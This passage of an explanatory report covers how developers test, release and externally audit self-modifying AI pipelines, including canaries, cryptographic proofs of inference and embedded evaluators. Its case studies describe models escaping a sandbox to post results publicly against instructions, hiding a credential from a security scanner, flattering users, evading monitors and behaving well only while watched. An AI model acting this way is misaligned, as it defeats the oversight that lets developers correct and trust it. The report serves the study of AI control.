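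If no suitable recording exists, the software monitors the next three real sessions instead, which provide very little evidence. When the failure has no history, the software treats it as having occurred in every earlier session. If it really occurred in half of them and the new rule does nothing, there is still an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one of the three sessions is free of the failure and the useless rule counts as an improvement. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that this trial is weaker and cannot detect damage to other tasks. They also assume that the agent does not try to get around the process.

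### What a canary can detect

Canaries are good at detecting changes in common failures. Suppose the incumbent fails on 1% of requests and the new version on 1.2%. After 5,000 requests, the standard error of the canary's failure rate is about 0.14 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. After 50,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.04 points, and the difference is clear.

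Rare failures are much harder to find. If each request fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ requests contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a new version fails once in 100,000 requests, the probability that a canary of 50,000 requests produces no failures is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the canary needs about $3/p$ requests, where $p$ is the failure rate per request. Here that is 300,000 requests.

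| Failure rate | Chance that 50,000 requests miss it | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 0% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 3,000,000 |

A canary that receives 5% of a million daily requests handles 50,000 in one day and 300,000 in six. If it shows no failures on the first day, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 16,700 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 60 failures a day once the new version handles all requests. That may be acceptable for failed code searches but not for deleted customer databases.

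The calculation also assumes that the monitor detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the canary needs 600,000 requests, or twelve days. A pipeline that promotes a new version every night cannot test each one alone for twelve days, and Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once because they can interfere with one another. The developer has to promote less often, give the canary more traffic or accept that it will miss rare faults. A promotion quota is therefore useful even if every promoted version is an improvement.

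### Failures that more requests do not reveal

Some failures appear only after the canary has ended. A coding agent may write a function that works today and breaks at the end of the financial year. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete unit of work takes, but the consequences of that work can take far longer to appear. Developers can keep checking a sample of finished jobs for months, although by then many later versions will probably have been built from the one they are checking.

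Other failures depend on whether the candidate detects that it is being observed. Real work gives it fewer cues than a test does, but if the canary release has extra monitoring that later ends, a candidate that detects the difference could behave well only while the monitoring lasts. Keeping the same monitoring after wider release removes that cue but requires continuing resources.

A canary can also miss faults that affect only a few customers. Developers often assign whole customers to the canary so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a job. If only one customer has the old database that triggers a fault, a canary covering 5% of customers has a 95% chance of leaving that customer out, however many requests the others send. Rotating customers through the canary or deliberately including unusual ones helps more than running it longer with the same group.

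A fault can also reach the control group. Google gives the example of a canary response that changes a user's next request, which then goes to the old version. With learning agents, the new version might save a bad skill in a shared memory, and the old version might use it. Both versions then get worse, and comparing them shows no difference. The canary therefore needs its own memory, and the stopping rule needs fixed limits as well as a comparison with the old version.

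Sending more traffic to a canary release doesn't help if the canary measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. A trial with a small share of users had gone well, and no release test measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company went ahead. It began to restore the earlier version three days after the release. People tend to like agreement, so a canary that measures user approval will favour a flattering model, and a larger canary will make that result look more certain.

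Withdrawing a version does not undo what it did. Restoring the old files will not recall an email, return a payment or make a published secret private again. An exposure limit therefore has to cover the kinds of action a new version may take as well as its share of requests.

### Internal use as the first release

In a self-modifying pipeline, letting employees use a new version before customers do is already a release, although software companies often think of it as testing. A new version that writes code, training examples or tests for its successor can pass on a fault before any customer has seen it. The risk is greatest at a company whose own models do much of the development work, as Claude does at Anthropic. The first canary therefore has to come before general internal use, and the new version should not help build its successor until it has passed that canary.

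OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited internal release revealed behavior no earlier evaluation had caught. The company gave a small part of its staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its instructions were to report results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. After an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results to a public code repository. In another case, it hid a login credential from a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

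OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the cases they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that there had been no serious circumvention since.

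The account shows that limited exposure worked as intended, but it gives no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself, and one looks too lenient. In that case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, and only a timeout prevented the damage.

The new monitor could pause a session, but the user then decided whether to continue. A user who wants the job finished is not a neutral judge of the alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule that the company adopted after the Hugging Face attack. When the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they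 are expected to pause the activity.

The rule applies to reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which powerful models use tools, so it covers a model long before release. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes. The long-horizon model needed about as long as those two periods combined to get out of its sandbox, so automatic isolation has to stop anything faster.

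### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied these lessons to GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its rules require safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model also had to pass alignment evaluations that could block its use, then go through a period of restricted deployment, before OpenAI made it broadly available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these steps and adds that the monitoring system pages people who can stop a workload.

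OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) limits the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with access for more defenders to follow. The ordinary release began two days after the confirmation with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "over the coming days", and the model was off by default for large business customers until their administrators enabled it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives this order but no traffic shares, minimum stage lengths or failure rate that would stop the rollout. OpenAI may have such rules internally, but from this account outsiders can tell only that the release was gradual, not whether bad results would have stopped it.

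OpenAI also ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence about fairly common faults, but if a disastrous action occurred once in 100,000 tasks, a sample of 54,000 would miss it 58% of the time.

The monitor that produces such flags has also become less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected, and its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed rather than how it behaves in ordinary use, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. Even so, a stopping rule that depends on the monitor is weaker if the model can evade the monitor.

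A release plan has to cover the harness as well as the model, as a later change to the system card shows. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. The model had already been in public use for weeks, but mostly in other products. An always-on agent has more time to act and more chances to save something harmful in its memory, so it needs its own canary release.

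### Withdrawing a version and its descendants

Suppose version 40 of the coding agent enters internal use on Monday and engineers find a serious fault in it on Friday. By then the pipeline has built versions 41 to 44 from it. It has also written training examples, saved skills and changed some of the company's code. Restoring version 39 stops version 40 from doing more harm but leaves all of this in place.

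| What version 40 left behind | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Later versions | Follow the parent digests | Withdraw them until they pass a test for the fault |
| Training examples | Check which version wrote each example | Remove them and retrain any model that used them |
| Memories and skills | Check which version saved each entry | Isolate them and retest the useful ones |
| Code and test cases | Check the version-control history | Review them again, and rescore candidates that a changed test judged |
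| Actions outside the company | Check the log of tool calls | Tell those affected and repair what can be repaired |

Parent digests are not enough to trace the case in the second row. Version 40 may have written training examples for a model on a separate branch. The two share no ancestor after version 39, but that model may have learned the same fault from the examples. The developer can find it only if every training example records which version wrote it. Deleting the examples does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so the safest repair is to return to weights saved before the examples entered training and retrain without them. For a large model, this could cost so much that the developer would be tempted to patch the fault and hope that nothing else had carried over.

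Preventing the spread is easier. The developer can quarantine version 40's training examples and skills until it commits the version, and use the last committed version to generate candidates in the meantime. Version 40 can still serve some customers and be the incumbent that new candidates have to beat. AIDE² used a similar division, with a fixed, human-built agent as its generator. This arrangement slows self-improvement. With 30 days on standby before commitment, the generator would always be at least a month old, and a developer racing its competitors may find that hard to accept.

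Quarantining a model also does not withdraw what it has already published outside the company. OpenAI's long-horizon model publicly posted a faster way to train a small language model in an open contest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the method and built on it. OpenAI could pause its own model but could not remove the method from competitors' work, though in this case the method was harmless and useful.

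## Checking from outside that the rules were followed

Every control described so far runs on the developer's own machines, and the developer usually writes the only account of how well it worked. A regulator, customer or hired evaluator who wants to check that account has to establish three facts:

1. The scorer ran unmodified, so the reported passes came from the agreed code and tasks.
2. The version in use is the version that passed.
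3. No candidate went unreported, so a developer that declares 100 candidates tried only 100.

Signatures help with the first two facts by linking the evaluator's verdict to particular files, although they don't prove that the test took place or that a server is running those files. They cannot prove the third, because a developer with 100 validly signed candidates may have tried 10,000 and signed only the best 100. Linking each log entry to the one before it would expose a deleted entry, but not a candidate that nobody logged. On the 500-task test, the best of 10,000 worthless candidates would typically score about 68%, compared with 65.5% for the best of 100.

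### Running the test inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change the program. The chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. An outsider who trusts the chip's supplier can then check what ran on somebody else's machine.

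Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this feature. It has five steps:

1. The environment starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a digest of the image together with the public key.
2. The developer and the evaluator each compare this statement with the image they expect. The developer then encrypts its weights so that only this environment can read them, and the evaluator does the same with its test code and data.
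3. The environment runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the digests of the weights, test code and test data to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When a user later sends a request, another environment loads the model and stops if its digest differs from the one in the log. Each reply carries a signed statement that links it to the tested model.

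Steps 1 to 4 show that the scorer ran unmodified, and step 5 shows that the version in use is the one tested. But the developer can still try any number of versions elsewhere and bring only the best one to the audit.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so the team reduced the weights to 4 bits each. The model produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the overhead of the protection. At the prices in the paper's results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead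 to perhaps 5 times. In 2025, however, such protection did not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

The 4-bit copy also scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (51.4%, against 58.9% for the 16-bit model). The protocol can prove that the copy came from the original, but the audit result applies only to the copy.

Both parties also have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such environments, and a developer that owns the machine has more time and better access than an ordinary intruder. Running the audit on two vendors' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but it also adds a second place from which the weights and tests could leak.

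### Proving what a model computed

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a hardware vendor. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a digest of the weights, and attaches a proof to a reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check that the committed weights produced the reply, without needing the weights or repeating the whole computation.

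The method relies on a property of polynomials: two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. The prover encodes every intermediate value of the computation in polynomials, and the rules that lead from one layer of the model to the next become equations between them. If the prover has cheated, some equation is false. A check at one random point, drawn from a field $F$ of possible points, then misses the cheating with probability at most

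$$\frac{d}{|F|}$$

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a field with about $2^{124}$ elements for these checks. Solberg puts the chance that a false claim survives any one round at $2^{-103}$, taking every part of the proof into account.

The equations need exact whole numbers. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and their results vary slightly depending on the hardware and how the server groups requests. The prover therefore defines an integer version of the model, and the developer has to serve that version.

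FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, handles the largest model so far. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
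| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Proving speed on one GPU | under 15 minutes per inference | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | about 110 tokens a second |
| Cost relative to running the model | not compared here | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Time to check a proof | 2.4 seconds (7-billion model) | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
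| Hides the weights | yes | no | yes |

The two ratios in the third row have different baselines because Solberg compares Sable with his own serving software, while Anthropic uses vLLM, a popular library. Progress has still been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

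Sable can prove 4,096 tokens for 6.4 cents, so proving one candidate's answers to 500 short tasks would cost $32, and doing this for all hundred nightly candidates would cost $3,200. Coding agents often need far more than 4,096 tokens for one task, and the longest proofs cover 16,384 tokens with Sable and 1,024 with FlashProve. A proof also covers only what the model wrote, not the harness, tools or unit tests, so an outsider who wants to confirm the score has to rerun the unit tests on the proved answers or run the scorer in trusted hardware.

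Checking the second fact, which version is in use, doesn't require a proof for every reply. An outsider could choose one reply in 1,000 to be proved after the developer has sent them all. At 72 times the ordinary cost of a reply, these proofs would add about 7% to the computing bill. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of replies, proving 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that model.

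This only works if customers receive the integer model's replies, which today's services do not provide. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Such mismatches are expected because, as Solberg notes, FlashProve's first choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. If the differences were independent, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match throughout. FlashProve offers a looser check that allows these differences, but it gives weaker assurance about the model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from ordinary commercial services, including randomly sampled replies, without changing how the services run. Song is the sole author and tested his own system, so the claim needs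 independent confirmation.

Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025), the server stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, and a checker who has the weights recomputes them and looks for a close match. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the server commit to all the intermediate values and then reveal those along a path through the network. With Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. Because the checker sees only a small part of the computation, it can miss a change confined to the rest.

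Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The proofs could show that a company serves only approved models, but not that it has stopped training others, because a model that answers no outside requests produces no proofs.

### Replaying recorded training

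An outsider can repeat part of the training to check how the developer produced a set of weights. The developer saves the full state of the run at regular intervals, records the order of the data and the random seeds, and publishes a digest of each save. The outsider picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the recorded steps from the save at the start of each, and compares the result with the next save.

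Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer used undeclared data in ten of them. Replaying 50 segments costs 5% as much as the original training and misses all ten about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the outsider has to replay about 260 segments, roughly a quarter of the run. Replay has no fixed limit on model size, but replaying a quarter of a frontier training run is very expensive.

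The comparison is exact only if both machines round numbers the same way. Liu and Tsai had trouble reproducing files from a simple conversion, and training has far more steps in which small differences can grow. If the outsider accepts a near match, the developer can hide small changes within the tolerance. The outsider also needs access to the weights and the training data, which a developer of closed models will want to keep secret.

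Researchers are trying to replace replay with proofs that reveal neither. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving one 512-token challenge takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. These times do not cover a training run.

Many candidates in a self-modifying pipeline change only prompts or harness code, so there is no training to replay. An outsider can instead check the scores by rerunning a few declared candidates on a few of their tasks. This takes little compute, but it provides no information about candidates that the developer did not declare.

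### Counting the computer time

Hidden candidates still use electricity and processors. Suppose a pipeline uses 1,000 GPU-hours to retrain the model for each candidate. The developer's logs show 100 candidates, or 100,000 GPU-hours, but the meters in its data centre show 140,000. The unlogged 40,000 hours could come from 40 undeclared candidates or from ordinary debugging, since engineers routinely restart crashed jobs and try out new code.

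The totals cannot settle which it was, but more detailed records can:

| Record | If there were 40 hidden candidates | If engineers were debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | About 40 groups of finished jobs, each adding up to roughly 1,000 hours | Many short jobs, often crashed or cancelled |
| Stored files | Complete sets of new weights, or traces of their deletion | Partial weights or none |
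| Scorer's access log | About 40 extra runs through the test tasks | Few full runs |
| Code loaded by each job | A different change in each group | The same change with small repairs |

The scorer's log is the best evidence if the evaluator keeps it, because the developer then cannot edit it. But it will not include candidates that the developer scored on its own copy of the public tasks. An outsider can also pick random hours from the unexplained 40,000 and ask what the machines were doing. Ten draws would almost certainly find a hidden candidate if half of those hours went to hidden candidates, but would miss it 78% of the time if there was only one.

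Matching totals do not prove that the developer declared every candidate. A developer could declare 1,000 GPU-hours for each of 100 candidates, use only 700 for each, and use the spare 30,000 to test 42 more. It could also rent unmetered machines. If the meters are accurate and cover every machine, they set an upper limit on the number of candidates. For example, if they record 140,000 hours and each candidate takes 1,000, the developer tried at most 140. The limit is much less useful when each candidate needs little compute. If testing a new prompt takes 10 GPU-hours, the 40,000 undeclared hours could hide 4,000 candidates.

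Outsiders do not yet have the figures for even this rough calculation. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, find no systematic reporting by AI companies or hardware vendors on three matters:

- the share of AI research that is automated
- the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI
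- how far improvements in models come from ideas that AI systems had

Accounts like the ones above would naturally start from the second figure. Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents inside these companies have insider-level access to code, data and models. Such an agent might also be able to alter the job records, so the meters and their logs need the same isolation as the scorer.

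Tools for this kind of checking are also at an early stage. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry jointly lead a consortium to build prototypes and set up hardware for testing them.

### When both sides have secrets

A developer will not give its weights to an outside evaluator who might leak them, because anyone with the weights can run the model. The evaluator will not share its hidden tests either, since the developer could train on them. The usual arrangements each expose either the weights or the tests.

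| Arrangement | Evaluator gets the weights | Developer sees the tests | What someone has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends tasks to the developer's service | no | yes | That the service runs the declared model |
| The developer gives the evaluator a copy of the model | yes | no | The evaluator's security |
| The developer runs the tasks and proves each reply | no | yes | The cryptography and the checking software |
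| Both load their files into trusted hardware | no | no | The hardware vendor |

Zero-knowledge proofs keep the developer's weights secret, but not the evaluator's prompts. The developer has to read the prompts to run the model on them, so the evaluator needs new tasks for the next round. Sable protects neither, which is why Solberg recommends it for open models. He estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

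Trusted hardware is the only one of the four arrangements that keeps both secrets, but the evaluator cannot see what happened during the test. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating it had detected, but an evaluator who receives only a final score cannot read the suspicious runs and may not know there were any.

The environment could encrypt the transcripts so that only the evaluator can read them, but the developer would then worry that the test code might smuggle out weights disguised as transcripts. The risk depends on how much data may leave. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 4 GB, while 500 transcripts of 20 KB each total 10 MB, enough to hold 0.25% of the weights. A developer could probably accept that risk once, but not every night. Both sides would do better to have a third party read the test code before it runs. In the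 protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the evaluator shares its code and data with a regulator, who could do this review.

### A company that grades its own automation

Outsiders take much on trust even when a company publishes figures. The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, for which Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Outsiders cannot see the list of tasks, the records the models read or the individual ratings.

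People nevertheless cite the figure as evidence in public debate. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites it when urging heads of government to prepare for much faster AI progress. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, cited Anthropic's charts as showing that research is becoming "closer and closer to fully autonomous".

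Simple rating errors probably do not explain the rise. If $x$ is the true share of tasks that Claude leads, $s$ the share of those that the rater recognises and $f$ the share of other tasks that it wrongly counts, the published figure is

$$s\,x + f\,(1-x)$$

In February this was below 1%, so $f$ must have been about 1% or less. If the rater and its error rates were the same in August, almost all of the 26% is real. But the error rates may have changed. A new rating model, a different way of dividing work into tasks, or more records written by Claude could each have raised the August figure. An outsider could test this by drawing a few hundred tasks from both months and having people rate them without seeing the model's ratings.

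Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, ran such a check on their own work. An AI assistant coded 114 papers on self-improving systems, and a person independently coded a random 30 of them. A third reader, who did not know which codes were whose, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. The assistant was wrong on about one code in five. This is a good reason to want human ratings of a sample from Anthropic's index, though the index's error rate may differ because rating research tasks is a different job.

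### What published studies report

The same census shows how little readers can verify even when researchers publish their methods. Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for preprints that mention recursive self-improvement and found 90 studies in which researchers apply the term to their own systems.

| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Any test of the final system beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
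| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Tests of two or more complete reruns of the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| For studies claiming a better improver, a comparison that isolates it | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The second row is probably too generous. Among the 22 of these studies in the human-checked sample, only 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% tested two or more reruns. The counts cover only what the papers report, and some researchers may have left out controls they ran or runs that failed. Sixty-six of the 90 studies describe a single run of the loop or do not give the number of runs, and a reader cannot tell whether a single reported run was the only one or the best of several.

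The number of accepted changes is poor evidence of progress. Suppose a gate accepts any candidate that beats the incumbent's recorded score, no candidate is really better, and the scores vary independently. The first candidate has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the second one in three, and so on, so the expected number of acceptances among $N$ candidates is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

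Under these assumptions, luck alone would produce an average of 4.2 acceptances from 99 candidates. The main AIDE² run accepted seven, which is not far above that, so the case for AIDE² depends on its external benchmarks instead.

An outside test can also repeat the loop's mistakes. If the outside grader shares a fraction $\lambda$ of the internal judge's bias, it will overstate the gain by $\lambda$ times the increase in that bias. For example, if selection has raised the bias by 10 points and the outside grader shares half of it, a system that has not improved will appear to have gained 5 points. Of the 25 studies with open-ended output, only one relied on human graders alone for its final test.

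The last row of the table concerns the most ambitious claim, that a loop has become better at making improvements. A rising score cannot prove this, because the system being improved and its improver both change. Suppose any improver gains 0.1 points from version A and 0.8 from version B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good although the two are equal. Running the loop for longer does not fix this. Researchers have to give both improvers the same starting version and budget, and then test what each produces.

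In MetaRSI, one of the four studies that did this, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. AIDE² made a related comparison, running an agent that the loop had discovered and the human-built agent three times each as candidate generators. Their final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, and AIDE² reported the result as inconclusive.

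## Who evaluates from outside, with what access and authority

An outsider can check a developer's proofs, logs and meters only if the developer agrees to show them or the law requires it to. Most access so far has been by agreement, largely on the developers' terms. Readers of an outside evaluation therefore need to know who paid for it, who chose the tests, what the evaluator could see, who was free to publish, and who could have stopped the release.

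### Five kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | What it can see | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything | The developer | The developer's management |
| Paid contractor | The developer | Both, by contract | Often only a model's answers, for a few days | The contractor, often with the developer's approval | The developer's management |
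| Embedded evaluator | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Internal models, training records and some staff | The evaluator, after redactions | The developer's management |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute | What the developer offers, or what a law lets it demand | The government | A regulator, if the law says so |
| Licensed auditor | The developer, or a pooled fund | The auditor, under public standards | Whatever the standards require | The auditor, with trade secrets removed | A regulator, or customers who insist on a clean audit |

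An internal team could follow every round of the nightly loop, but it works for the people whose product it is judging. A government institute is independent of them but may have very little access. The UK's AI Security Institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can only send prompts and read answers. The middle level adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. At the highest, the evaluator can read all the model's internal activity and retrain it. All three levels concern a single model, so an evaluator of the nightly loop would also need the records of rejected candidates.

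Licensed auditors for frontier AI are still a proposal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI and its decision-making, and want a supervisory body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, and being sure that a developer hid no candidates would require something close to that level. Several contributors to the paper work for evaluators, which would gain business from such a system.

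### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Such evaluators could watch a pipeline run instead of testing only what it produces. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

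Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's evaluators will be able to observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it told reporters that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer,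 a condition Accenture does not seem to meet. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funds.

OpenAI took two months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors with different jobs:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
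- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and sets its own priorities within that run. The two also plan a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The last of these is closer to engineering help than to an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens it to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

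Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. METR's first assessment is also narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had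 fired and its former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September pledge an overpromise.

Apollo's right to publish is better protected than its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a pipeline tried 10,000 candidates when the records show 100. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could not publish the engineer's figure. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and how this limited its conclusions.

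### Short deadlines and good relations

Evaluators describe much weaker terms for ordinary pre-release testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra and got four. According to AEF-1, an industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says companies can nearly dictate the terms because an evaluator that refuses them gets no access.

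METR has been the most open about how this affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used those models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could leave at any point without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private results and left, just as they can't tell how many candidates were tested before one score was published.

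METR also admits that, to keep good working relationships, it accepted many redactions without protest and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It depends on AI companies for unreleased models and free computing, though it takes no payment from them and reports about $71 million in recent funding commitments from others. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, which is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations.

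Better access can still come with limits on what the public learns. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not say what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

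### What the rules require

| Rule | Status | What it does | Does it reach internal loops? |
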